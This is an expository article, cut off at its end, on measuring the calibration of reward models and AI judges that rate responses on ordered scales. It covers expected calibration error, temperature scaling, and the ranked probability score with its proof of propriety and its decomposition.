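# Scoring the calibration of reward models and AI judges on ordinal rating scales

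## Ratings, forecasts and what calibration means on an ordered scale

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain. The same test applies to programs that grade the output of language models. These programs rate a response on an ordered scale, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, and many give a probability for each rating. Together, these probabilities forecast the rating a person would give. A rain forecast has only two possible outcomes, but a rating forecast can miss by one step or by four, and the usual measure of calibration ignores the size of the miss.

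The grader is either a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is a language model trained on human judgments to turn a prompt and a response into a number, the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and a training algorithm then adjusts another language model, the policy, towards responses that earn high rewards. An AI judge is usually an off-the-shelf language model that receives a response with written instructions and replies with a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes judges that score one response at a time from judges that compare two.

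Many reward models learn only from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 under this model as σ(r₁ − r₂). The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which the logistic function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. A model of this kind can rank responses to a prompt, but it needs ordered labels to produce a rating forecast that can be checked.

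### Where ordered labels come from

NVIDIA's public data set *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has labels of this sort for 21,362 responses. The project engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On helpfulness, a 4 means that the response fits the spirit of the request completely, a 3 that there is "still some room for improvement", a 2 that it misses the user's overall goal in some way, and a 0 that it is useless. These steps need not be equally far apart, since a response rated 3 may lack only some polish, while one rated 2 may miss the point of the request. The numbers are also a convention. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses very similar wording but puts 5 at the top, so a 4 there means only "mostly helpful".

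The other common label is a graded preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses and had them choose from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, so that they had to pick a side. The researchers then averaged the three most similar choices for each pair and rounded the result, which can still produce a 0 (for example, from −1, −1 and +1). They excluded the 22% of pairs labelled 0 from training.

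### Four ways to get a forecast

The most direct method reads the forecast off the judge's next-token probabilities. Just before a language model writes its rating, it has a score zₖ for every digit k that it might write. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, convert these into a forecast by normalising over the valid ratings only:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, applied this approach to 96,800 journal articles, which a small version of ChatGPT graded on the four-step quality scale of the UK's national research assessment. In one case the digit 3 had a probability of 0.9968, the digit 2 had 0.0032 and the digit 4 had 0.00005. The interface returned only the five most likely tokens, and 1 was not among them, so it got a probability of zero. That zero reflects the interface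 rather than the model, but any score that takes the logarithm of the probability penalizes it heavily when the correct grade is 1.

Normalising can also hide how much probability a judge puts on tokens that are not ratings. If a judge puts 0.5 on the digits and 0.5 on formatting marks, rescaling produces a forecast that looks complete. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-RUBRIC* that some probability always falls on non-rating tokens. They kept the raw values so that a large amount would remain visible, although with their prompts the amount was tiny.

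Written reasoning causes a larger distortion. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o explain itself before scoring single responses, the average standard deviation of its rating distribution on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that probabilities read off after the reasoning are biased because they depend on the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write, and another chain might have led to another rating.

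Their remedy is repeated sampling. The judge reasons and rates many times, and the share of runs that end in each rating becomes the forecast. Sampling also works when a provider hides token probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), for example, falls back on ten samples. With only ten draws, a rating with a true probability of 0.05 will be missing about 60% of the time. Sampling also causes a subtler problem, which Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) work out in general in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. Suppose the judge's underlying probabilities are exactly right, and rating 4 has a probability of 0.3 for every response. Occasionally six of the ten draws will be 4, making the forecast 0.6. Among the responses with that forecast, people still give a 4 only 30% of the time. Sampling alone has made the forecasts miscalibrated at individual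 values, although they are still right on average.

A third method asks the judge for a percentage for each rating. Thelwall and Yang tried this on the same articles, and more than half of the answers were the same four percentages, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The model put 40% on the third rating for articles where more than 90% of its highest-percentage scores were for that rating.

Studies of public opinion suggest the opposite. Both *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cite work in which stated distributions were closer than token probabilities to those of human populations, because token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers. The two findings may be compatible, since a generic, widely spread distribution can resemble a divided public while carrying almost no information about the article being rated. Sampling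 single answers from a model can also give very different results from asking the same model to state a distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which used travel destinations, repeated single choices fell on very few answers, while stated distributions covered about 35.

The last method derives the forecast from a single hidden score. Cut-points divide a continuous line into ratings, and the probability of each rating depends on where the response's score lies relative to them. Maia Polo and colleagues model human and AI ratings this way. HelpSteer2 uses a related method, in which the reward model outputs one number for each of the five attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues rescale each number to a value r between 0 and 1 and spread it into a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r), which they cut into ratings. The variance is r(1 − r)/25,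 so the standard deviation never exceeds 0.4 of a rating step. Two responses with the same score always get the same forecast, even if people agree about one and disagree about the other. A single hidden score also makes it hard to forecast that a response will be rated either excellent or terrible, because probability spreads outward from one point.

### Whose rating is the right one?

Human raters disagree, so we have to choose what the forecast should predict. Suppose five people rate a response 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The majority label is 4 and the average is 3.8. The distribution of labels, which Lyu and colleagues define as the share of raters who chose each rating, is 0.2 for rating 2, 0.6 for rating 4 and 0.2 for rating 5. The ideal forecast gives rating 4 a probability of 1 if the target is the majority label, but only 0.6 if the target is the label of a rater picked at random.

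Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed how much this choice matters in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used a language task with three unordered labels and 100 human votes per item, and constructed a forecaster that reproduced the human vote shares exactly. Its top label always matched the majority label, but its confidence was well below 1, so its expected calibration error was 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier had a lower error, 0.14. The paper's title goes further than this result requires, because the problem comes from using the majority label. The same forecaster would be calibrated if measured against randomly picked raters.

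Averaging ratings treats the steps of the scale as equally spaced, as Hashemi and colleagues point out about their own method, and it can produce a rating that nobody gave, such as a 3 from a 2 and a 4. Filtering ratings also affects calibration. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three in closest agreement, and dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This removed about half of all annotations. The filtering probably helps a reward model learn, but a forecast calibrated to the remaining ratings will be too confident about what the next unfiltered rater will say.

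### Four levels of calibration

Even with the target settled, "calibrated" can mean several things. Imagine a judge that grades 20 responses for harm from 1 to 4. Ten responses get forecast A and ten get forecast B. (Real checks need far more cases.)

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Human ratings under A | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
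| Forecast B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human ratings under B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Y is the human rating, pₖ is the forecast probability of rating k, and Fₖ = p₁ + … + pₖ is the forecast probability of a rating of at most k.

- Top rating only: among cases where the likeliest rating has probability s, that rating occurs with frequency s. The judge passes. Both forecasts favour rating 2 with 0.4, and people gave a 2 in 8 of the 20 cases.
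- Each rating separately: P(Y = k | pₖ = s) = s for every k. The judge passes again. Ratings 1 and 4 match exactly under each forecast. Rating 3 has 0.2 in both, and 4 of the 20 responses received it.
- Each boundary: P(Y ≤ k | Fₖ = s) = s for every k below the top. Here the judge fails. Forecast A gives 0.5 to "at most 2" and forecast B gives 0.7, while the observed frequency is 0.6 under both.
- The whole forecast: P(Y = k | p₁, …, p_K) = pₖ for every k, where K is the number of steps. The judge fails, since under forecast A rating 2 occurs half the time instead of 40%.

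The failure at the boundary matters if a pipeline blocks responses rated 3 or more. Its operator will believe that the A responses carry a 50% risk and the B responses 30%, when both carry 40%. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021), a medical statistics paper, suggests that boundaries may be the more sensible thing to check on an ordered scale, depending on the decisions the forecast supports.

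Calibration of the whole forecast implies the other three levels, but boundary calibration and rating-by-rating calibration do not imply each other. For example, suppose forecast A changes to 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and forecast B to 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1. If people give the four ratings 1, 6, 2 and 1 times under A and 3, 2, 4 and 1 times under B, every boundary now passes but rating 2 fails. Rating-by-rating calibration also does not guarantee calibration for the most probable rating. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of 40 cases that pass for each class separately, although in the 20 cases where the highest probability is 0.4, the most probable class is correct only 35% of the time.

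The strongest level is also the hardest to test, because few responses share exactly the same set of probabilities. Researchers therefore usually test a weaker level, but the names for the levels vary between papers. Silva Filho and colleagues use "confidence calibration" for the most probable rating, "classwise calibration" for each rating and "multiclass calibration" for the whole forecast. Resin and colleagues call the last one "auto-calibration". They use "marginal calibration" only to mean that the average forecast equals the overall distribution of human ratings, but other authors use that name for the check on each rating. The average forecast of the judge in the table also matches the overall distribution of human ratings, but the judge still fails at the boundary.

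### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it gave all 20 responses in the table the forecast 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, it would pass at all four levels, because those are the overall human frequencies, but an operator couldn't use its forecasts to decide which responses to block. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast on few ratings. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong. A good forecast is as sharp as it can be while remaining calibrated.

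Ranking ability is different from calibration. A judge that rates every response exactly one step too high ranks them all correctly but is badly calibrated. The reverse is true of the constant forecast, which is calibrated but cannot rank anything. Thelwall and Yang measured only rank correlation, because ChatGPT used a narrower range of scores than the human experts and had a different average. Scores weighted by token probabilities did best by that measure in 24 of 34 fields, but this is little evidence of whether the probabilities were right.

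Suppose a human rates a response 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and two judges forecast that rating. Both forecasts put 0.3 on rating 4, but the near forecast puts the other 0.7 on rating 3, while the far forecast puts it on rating 1. A single case cannot show whether either judge is calibrated, but most people would prefer the near forecast because most of its probability is only one point off. The far forecast might still be honest, for instance if the response's answer is either correct or worthless and the judge has no way to determine which. Which forecast should score better, and what scoring rule would justify that without teaching judges to hedge towards the middle of the scale?

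## What expected calibration error measures and what it ignores

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, compares how confident a judge is with how often it is right. It ignores how far off a wrong rating is, so the near forecast scores no better than the far one.

The standard version uses only the most probable rating. The probability of that rating is the judge's confidence, and the judge is right if the human gave the same rating. To compute ECE, divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sort the responses into them by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of responses the judge got right, ignoring the sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of responses:

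ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share the judge got right and conf_b is its average confidence. According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, researchers usually pick 10, 15 or 20 bins. This example has 20 responses and five bins, two of them empty:

| Confidence | Responses | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
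|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

ECE = (5/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.10) + (10/20 × 0.20) = 0.15

The judge is too cautious in the lowest of these bins and too confident in the other two. The total does not show this because the formula uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

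### Versions for each rating and each boundary

The same calculation works for any yes-or-no event that has a forecast probability. The per-rating version computes an ECE for each rating k, where the event is "the human gave rating k" and the probability is pₖ, then averages the K results. Many papers call this average classwise ECE or static calibration error.

In the boundary version, the event is "the human gave at most k", the probability is Fₖ, and the average is over the K−1 boundaries. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* splits the scale the same way but fits a calibration line at each split instead of using bins.

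The judge with forecasts A and B in the previous section gets different scores from different versions of ECE. If each distinct probability gets its own bin, the judge's top-rating ECE and per-rating ECE are both 0, but its error at the boundary between ratings 2 and 3 is 0.1. Averaging that with the zero errors at the other two boundaries gives 0.033. Because the average can make a serious error look minor, a pipeline with a single action level should report the error at that level's boundary separately.

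The choice of version can also decide which method wins. Kim, Chung and Jang (2024), in *Calibration of Ordinal Regression Networks*, trained image classifiers with eleven different loss functions on four ordinal tasks. One task was to grade endoscopy images on a four-level severity scale. Label smoothing, which trains towards slightly blurred labels, had the lowest top-class ECE there, at 0.059, narrowly ahead of the researchers' own method at 0.065. On per-class error the order reversed, with 0.66 for label smoothing and 0.51 for their method. (A plain average over four classes cannot exceed 0.5, so these per-class figures must be on some other scale, and only their order is informative.)

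Neither number depended on the order of the classes, so Kim and colleagues had to check order separately, by counting how many forecasts had a single peak. With label smoothing, only 78% of the forecasts for the endoscopy images did. But a forecast with two peaks, like the far forecast, can still reflect the real uncertainty.

### Near misses and far misses

Suppose two judges each rate 100 responses with a confidence of 0.7, and each is right 70 times. The first judge's 30 wrong ratings are all one step off, while the second's are all three steps off. Both have a top-rating ECE of 0, but the mean absolute error of their top ratings is 0.3 for the first judge and 0.9 for the second.

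The other two versions of ECE use the whole forecast, but whether they distinguish these judges depends on where each judge puts its remaining 0.3 of probability. In every row of the next table, the judge puts a probability of 0.7 on rating 4 of a five-step scale, and people give a 4 to 70 of the 100 responses.

| Rating with the other 0.3 | The other 30 human ratings | Mean absolute error | Top-rating ECE | Per-rating ECE | Boundary ECE |
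|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | all 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | all 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| 1 | all 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In the last two rows, the judge puts a probability of 0.3 on the wrong rating, one step from where it belongs in one row and two steps away in the other. Per-rating ECE is the same in both rows. Boundary ECE reflects the order of the scale in that it doubles when the misplaced probability crosses two boundaries instead of one.

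It still gives 0 to both of the first two rows, because both forecasts are fully calibrated and no measure of calibration can rank one above the other. But the first forecast leaves an operator unsure between neighbouring ratings, while the second could mean either a good response or a terrible one. Giving credit for near misses requires a score that also rewards forecasts for being concentrated in the right part of the scale.

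### Low ECE without a good judge

The constant forecast from the previous section, which gives every response the base rates (the overall share of each human rating), has an ECE of 0 in all three versions. As Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explain in *Know What You Don't Know*, this is because all the predictions fall in the same bin, and the average outcome in that bin is the average of the whole data set. A developer who tunes a judge on ECE alone can therefore get a perfect score by making it ignore the responses.

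*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges, tested how well different methods recovered average ratings and the share of items rated 7 or more. Raw judge scores had a median error of 24 percentage points in that share. A constant that used no judge input had a median error of 0.0 percentage points, and it was off by only 0.001 rating points on the average. Although these are errors in overall figures and not ECE, any measure on which a constant can score well, including ECE, needs the constant's result reported beside it.

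High accuracy also keeps ECE low. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) prove in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* that the top-class ECE of a consistently overconfident classifier is at most 1 minus its accuracy. A judge that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.05. If the same judge were right 60% of the time on harder responses, still with 100% confidence, its ECE would be 0.40. An ECE from an easy test set is thus weak evidence about how a judge expresses uncertainty.

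### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the number of bins. If all 20 responses in the first table go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.65, so ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.10. It falls because the judge's underconfidence in one of the original bins cancels part of its overconfidence elsewhere.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel completely within a bin. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of the 100 responses where its confidence is 0.65, and on 65 of the 100 where its confidence is 0.75. Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.10. Five equal-width bins put them together, so average confidence and the share right are both 0.70, and ECE is 0.

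Narrower bins avoid this cancellation, but they make the second problem worse. If a perfectly calibrated judge has a confidence of 0.7 on each of the ten responses in a bin, it will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Any other result adds to ECE, because the formula counts chance deviations in either direction as error. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is 0.11, falling to about 0.04 with 100 responses and 0.01 with 1,000.

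Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. If the bins keep narrowing as data accumulate, but the number of cases per bin stays bounded, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster never falls to 0. They call this a noise floor. So a judge tested on 200 responses will tend to have a higher ECE than an equally good judge tested on 20,000, and an ECE of 0.03 means little unless the study also gives the number of responses per bin.

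A simulation can estimate the floor for a particular study. It draws artificial human ratings from the judge's own forecasts, computes ECE, and repeats this many times. The resulting values are what a perfectly calibrated judge would get with the same forecasts and sample size. If the real ECE lies within their usual range, the study has found no evidence of miscalibration.

Equal-width bins are especially likely to hide errors for rare ratings. Suppose people give 20 of 1,000 responses a harm rating of 5. A judge assigns that rating a probability of 0.04 for half of the responses and 0 for the other half, which contains all 20 responses rated 5. With ten bins, all of these probabilities fall in the lowest bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.02. The ECE for rating 5 is therefore 0, even though the judge gave the higher probability only to responses that people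 did not rate 5.

*Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) attributes a failure of per-class ECE to this crowding of cases into one bin and suggests bins with equal numbers of cases as a remedy. With two such bins, the harm judge's error becomes 0.04, which is still small for such a bad forecast because probabilities near 0 leave little room for large gaps.

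Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose a measure without bins. They sort the cases by forecast probability, keep a running total of outcome minus probability, and divide the difference between the total's highest and lowest points by the number of cases. They consider the absence of bins important for regulation, because an analyst who can choose the bins can influence the result. However, the constant forecast still does well by this measure, and the measure still ignores the distance between ratings when applied to top ratings alone.

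These choices can change how recalibration methods rank. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked eight methods on the same set of images using 32 variants of calibration error, and the rankings differed greatly.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce ECE after training. It raises every probability in a forecast to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1:

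P_T(k) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The temperature T is a single number that developers fit on human-rated responses, usually by minimising the log score. Values above 1 flatten the forecast, and values below 1 sharpen it.

Suppose a judge gives ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.81 and 0.09 for each of 16 responses, and people rate nine of the responses 4. The judge's confidence is 0.81 but it is right only 56% of the time, so its ECE is about 0.25. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0, 0.06, 0.19, 0.56 and 0.19. Confidence now equals accuracy, so ECE is 0. The most likely rating is still 4 for every response, because taking square roots preserves the order of the probabilities. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) likewise states that temperature scaling reduces calibration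 error while leaving accuracy unchanged.

Temperature scaling does not use the order of the ratings. If the other seven people all gave a 3, the corrected forecast puts only 0.19 on 3, which occurs 44% of the time, and another 0.19 on 5, which never occurs. Top-rating ECE is still 0. Temperature scaling also cannot correct a judge whose ratings are always one step too high, and it leaves zero probabilities at zero.

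On a rating scale, temperature scaling can change which of two responses ranks higher, even though it doesn't change accuracy. Many pipelines rank responses by expected rating, the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. The forecast in the example has an expected rating of 3.98 before scaling and 3.88 after. A second response with probability 0.52 on rating 3 and 0.48 on rating 5 goes from 3.96 to 3.98 and overtakes it.

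Temperature scaling also has only one parameter, which is sometimes too few. Park and colleagues found it inadequate for calibrating process reward models, which grade each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer.

### Common repairs for ordered scales

The boundary version is the best of the usual fixes because it accounts for how far a judge has misplaced its probability, but it does not solve the problem of the constant forecast.

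Another fix counts a judge as right if its top rating is within one step of the human's, and uses the total probability on the top rating and its neighbours as the confidence. Suppose people give a set of responses ratings from 1 to 4, and a judge always puts all its probability one step higher. Its within-one-step confidence is 1 and it always counts as right, so its ECE is 0, while its ordinary top-rating ECE is 1. If the scale measures harm and the pipeline blocks responses the judge rates 4 or higher, it will block every response that people rated 3. The tolerance suits random disagreement between neighbouring ratings, but it also hides a consistent bias, which is often easier to correct than random disagreement.

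Some researchers merge ratings into tiers instead, such as the bad, normal and good regions in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). If a scale from 1 to 9 becomes 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, a judge's 4 counts as right when the human gave a 6, but a judge's 3 counts as wrong when the human gave a 4, even though the second pair is closer. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* advises against merging ordered outcomes into two groups, because this loses information, can combine cases that need different treatment, and can create a very mixed category. These objections also apply to three tiers. Tiers are easiest to justify when a pipeline's decisions depend only on which tier a rating falls in, but even then, ECE can be computed at the 3/4 and 6/7 boundaries to measure calibration for those decisions without discarding the original ratings.

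Pairwise ECE checks only the probability that one response beats another, so a good result does not show that the forecasts for single ratings are right. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the metric as common, and *WildReward* (2026) reports it for a model trained by ordinal regression.

### When ECE is worth reporting

ECE is easy to interpret: a value of 0.15 means that, averaged over the bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points. It also measures miscalibration alone, which a proper scoring rule does not do by itself. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between a probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, because the event fails to happen 30% of the time. If one judge has a worse Brier score than another, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, or calibrated but less informative.

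Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting calibration error together with a proper score for this reason, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports both ten-bin ECE and the Brier score. The proper score shows that the constant forecast is poor, and ECE helps explain a bad score. The ranked probability score can itself be split into a calibration part and a part that measures how well the forecasts distinguish responses.

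How much calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. Park and colleagues point out that picking the best of several candidates requires only a correct ranking. An operator who blocks responses above a stated risk needs accurate probabilities. If her judge ranks responses well but has a high ECE at the action level, a simple recalibration may be enough. A low ECE with a poor proper score suggests that the judge cannot distinguish between the responses, which rescaling its probabilities will not fix.

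## Scoring rules that take distance into account

A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast and the rating observed for it, and a judge's score is the average of these numbers over many responses. Scoring rules need no bins, and they can penalise a far miss more than a near one. It is hard to give credit for near misses without rewarding a judge for reporting the wrong probabilities.

### Proper and improper scores

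Suppose a forecaster believes that the K ratings have probabilities q₁, …, q_K but may report any forecast. A scoring rule is proper if, given her beliefs, no report has a better expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. It treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent work uses the opposite convention, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, and the log, Brier and ranked probability scores below are all penalties.

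Propriety matters even though a reward model has no beliefs to misreport, because developers use scores to choose between models and to tune them. An improper score can lead them to prefer the model with the worse probabilities.

The simplest score for a forecast is the probability it gave to the rating that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and count it among the rules that are improper despite their intuitive appeal. If the true probabilities on a three-step scale are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a forecast that reports them scores 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34 on average, but a forecast that puts all the probability on the middle rating scores 0.40.

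### The log, Brier and ranked probability scores

Three strictly proper rules are in common use. If y is the human's rating, they are:

Log score = −ln p_y

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)², where oₖ is 1 for the observed rating and 0 for the others

RPS = 1/(K−1) × Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², summing over the K−1 boundaries, where Oₖ is 1 if the human's rating is at most k and 0 otherwise

Dividing by K−1 keeps the ranked probability score (RPS) between 0 and 1. Not everyone does this, and without the division, a score on a five-step scale is four times as large.

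The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories. Constantinou and Fenton report in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting models* that Murphy showed it to be strictly proper that same year and sensitive to distance in 1970. Weather forecasters have relied on it ever since. In *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) describe its recognition in machine learning as recent, and they use it to build sets of neighbouring ratings that contain the true one with a chosen frequency.

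The near and far forecasts from the first section show the difference between the three rules. Both put 0.3 on the human's rating of 4, and the other 0.7 is on rating 3 in the near forecast and on rating 1 in the far one. The log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.204 for both, because it depends only on the probability of the observed rating. The Brier score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 for both. It includes the misplaced 0.7 but takes no account of where on the scale that probability lies. The RPS compares the forecasts at each boundary:

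| Boundary | Near Fₖ | Far Fₖ | Outcome Oₖ | Near squared gap | Far squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 or less | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 or less | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.1225 | 0.3675 |

The far forecast scores three times as badly because its misplaced probability is on the wrong side of three boundaries instead of one.

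A second formula for the same score makes the role of distance easier to see. Gneiting and Raftery give it for the continuous version of the RPS, and it carries over to ratings numbered 1 to K:

(K−1) × RPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the human's rating, and the second reduces the penalty for forecasts that spread their probability over several ratings. For the near forecast, this gives 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, and dividing by K−1 = 4 gives 0.1225. A forecast that puts all its probability on one rating has no spread, so its RPS is the number of steps between that rating and the human's, divided by K−1.

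The RPS also handles probabilities of zero better than the log score does. The interface gave no probability to grade 1 for the article from Thelwall and Yang's study. If grade 1 were correct, the article's RPS would be about 0.66, but its log score would be infinite, and so would the average log score over the whole data set.

### Why the RPS is strictly proper

Each squared gap in the RPS is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, "is the rating at most k?", so the RPS is the average Brier score over the boundaries. (For such questions the usual definition has one squared term, as in the previous section. The formula above, with a term for each answer, gives twice as much.)

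Let Qₖ be the true probability of a rating of at most k. The outcome Oₖ is then 1 with probability Qₖ, and the expected squared gap is

Qₖ(1 − Fₖ)² + (1 − Qₖ)Fₖ² = (Fₖ − Qₖ)² + Qₖ(1 − Qₖ)

The forecaster has no influence on Qₖ(1 − Qₖ). The other term is 0 if Fₖ = Qₖ and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast minimises the expected score at that boundary. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when outcomes at different boundaries depend on each other, so a forecast minimises the expected RPS only if Fₖ = Qₖ at every boundary. Subtracting neighbouring values then gives pₖ = Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁ = Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁ = qₖ for every category.

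The last step needs all the boundaries because the Brier score at a single boundary is proper but not strictly proper for the whole forecast. Moving probability between ratings on the same side of that boundary leaves the score unchanged.

The proof also shows that giving credit for near misses does not reward a judge for hedging towards the middle of the scale. For example, if a response is either correct or worthless, people might rate it 4 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Forecasting exactly these probabilities, with both peaks, gives the best expected RPS, 0.1575. Putting all the probability on rating 2, close to the average of 1.9, gives 0.325, and putting it all on rating 3 gives 0.425.

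By the same reasoning, when raters disagree, averaging the RPS over them rewards a forecast that matches their vote shares. For the five ratings 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5 from the first section, reporting the vote shares gives an average RPS of 0.12, and certainty on the majority rating gives 0.15. Scoring against the majority label alone would instead favor certainty, with a score of 0 compared with 0.03 for the vote shares.

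### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A judge's average RPS depends on its calibration, on how well it tells responses apart, and on how predictable the human ratings are. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits into three corresponding parts. To get them for the RPS, group the responses by forecast. Within a group, let Gₖ be the share of responses that people rated at most k, and let Bₖ be the same share in the whole data set. Then:

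average RPS = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- uncertainty = 1/(K−1) × Σₖ Bₖ(1 − Bₖ)
- resolution = 1/(K−1) × Σₖ mean of (Gₖ − Bₖ)²
- reliability = 1/(K−1) × Σₖ mean of (Fₖ − Gₖ)²

The means are over responses. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better.

The split follows from the identity in the proof. Within a group, Gₖ replaces the true probability, and the average squared gap is (Fₖ − Gₖ)² + Gₖ(1 − Gₖ). Averaging Gₖ(1 − Gₖ) over the groups gives Bₖ(1 − Bₖ) minus the variance of Gₖ.

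The judge with forecasts A and B from the first section is a convenient example. It was off by 0.1 at the boundary between ratings 2 and 3 and right at the other two boundaries.

| Boundary | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 or less | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3 or less | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average (RPS) | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.183 |

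Correcting the miscalibration would lower the RPS only from 0.183 to 0.180. Nearly all of the score comes from the uncertainty term, so the judge's main weakness is that it hardly distinguishes one response from another.

Recalibration cannot increase a judge's resolution. Bröcker proves that a forecast computed from another forecast never has more resolution than the original, and a recalibration method such as temperature scaling takes the judge's forecast as its only input. It can shrink the reliability term, but more resolution requires new information about the responses, which could come from a better prompt or a better model.

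Splitting the RPS into components requires grouping forecasts, although computing the RPS does not. Judges rarely repeat a forecast exactly, so an analyst has to group similar ones, which leads to the same problems with bins and small samples that ECE has.

### What the constant forecast scores

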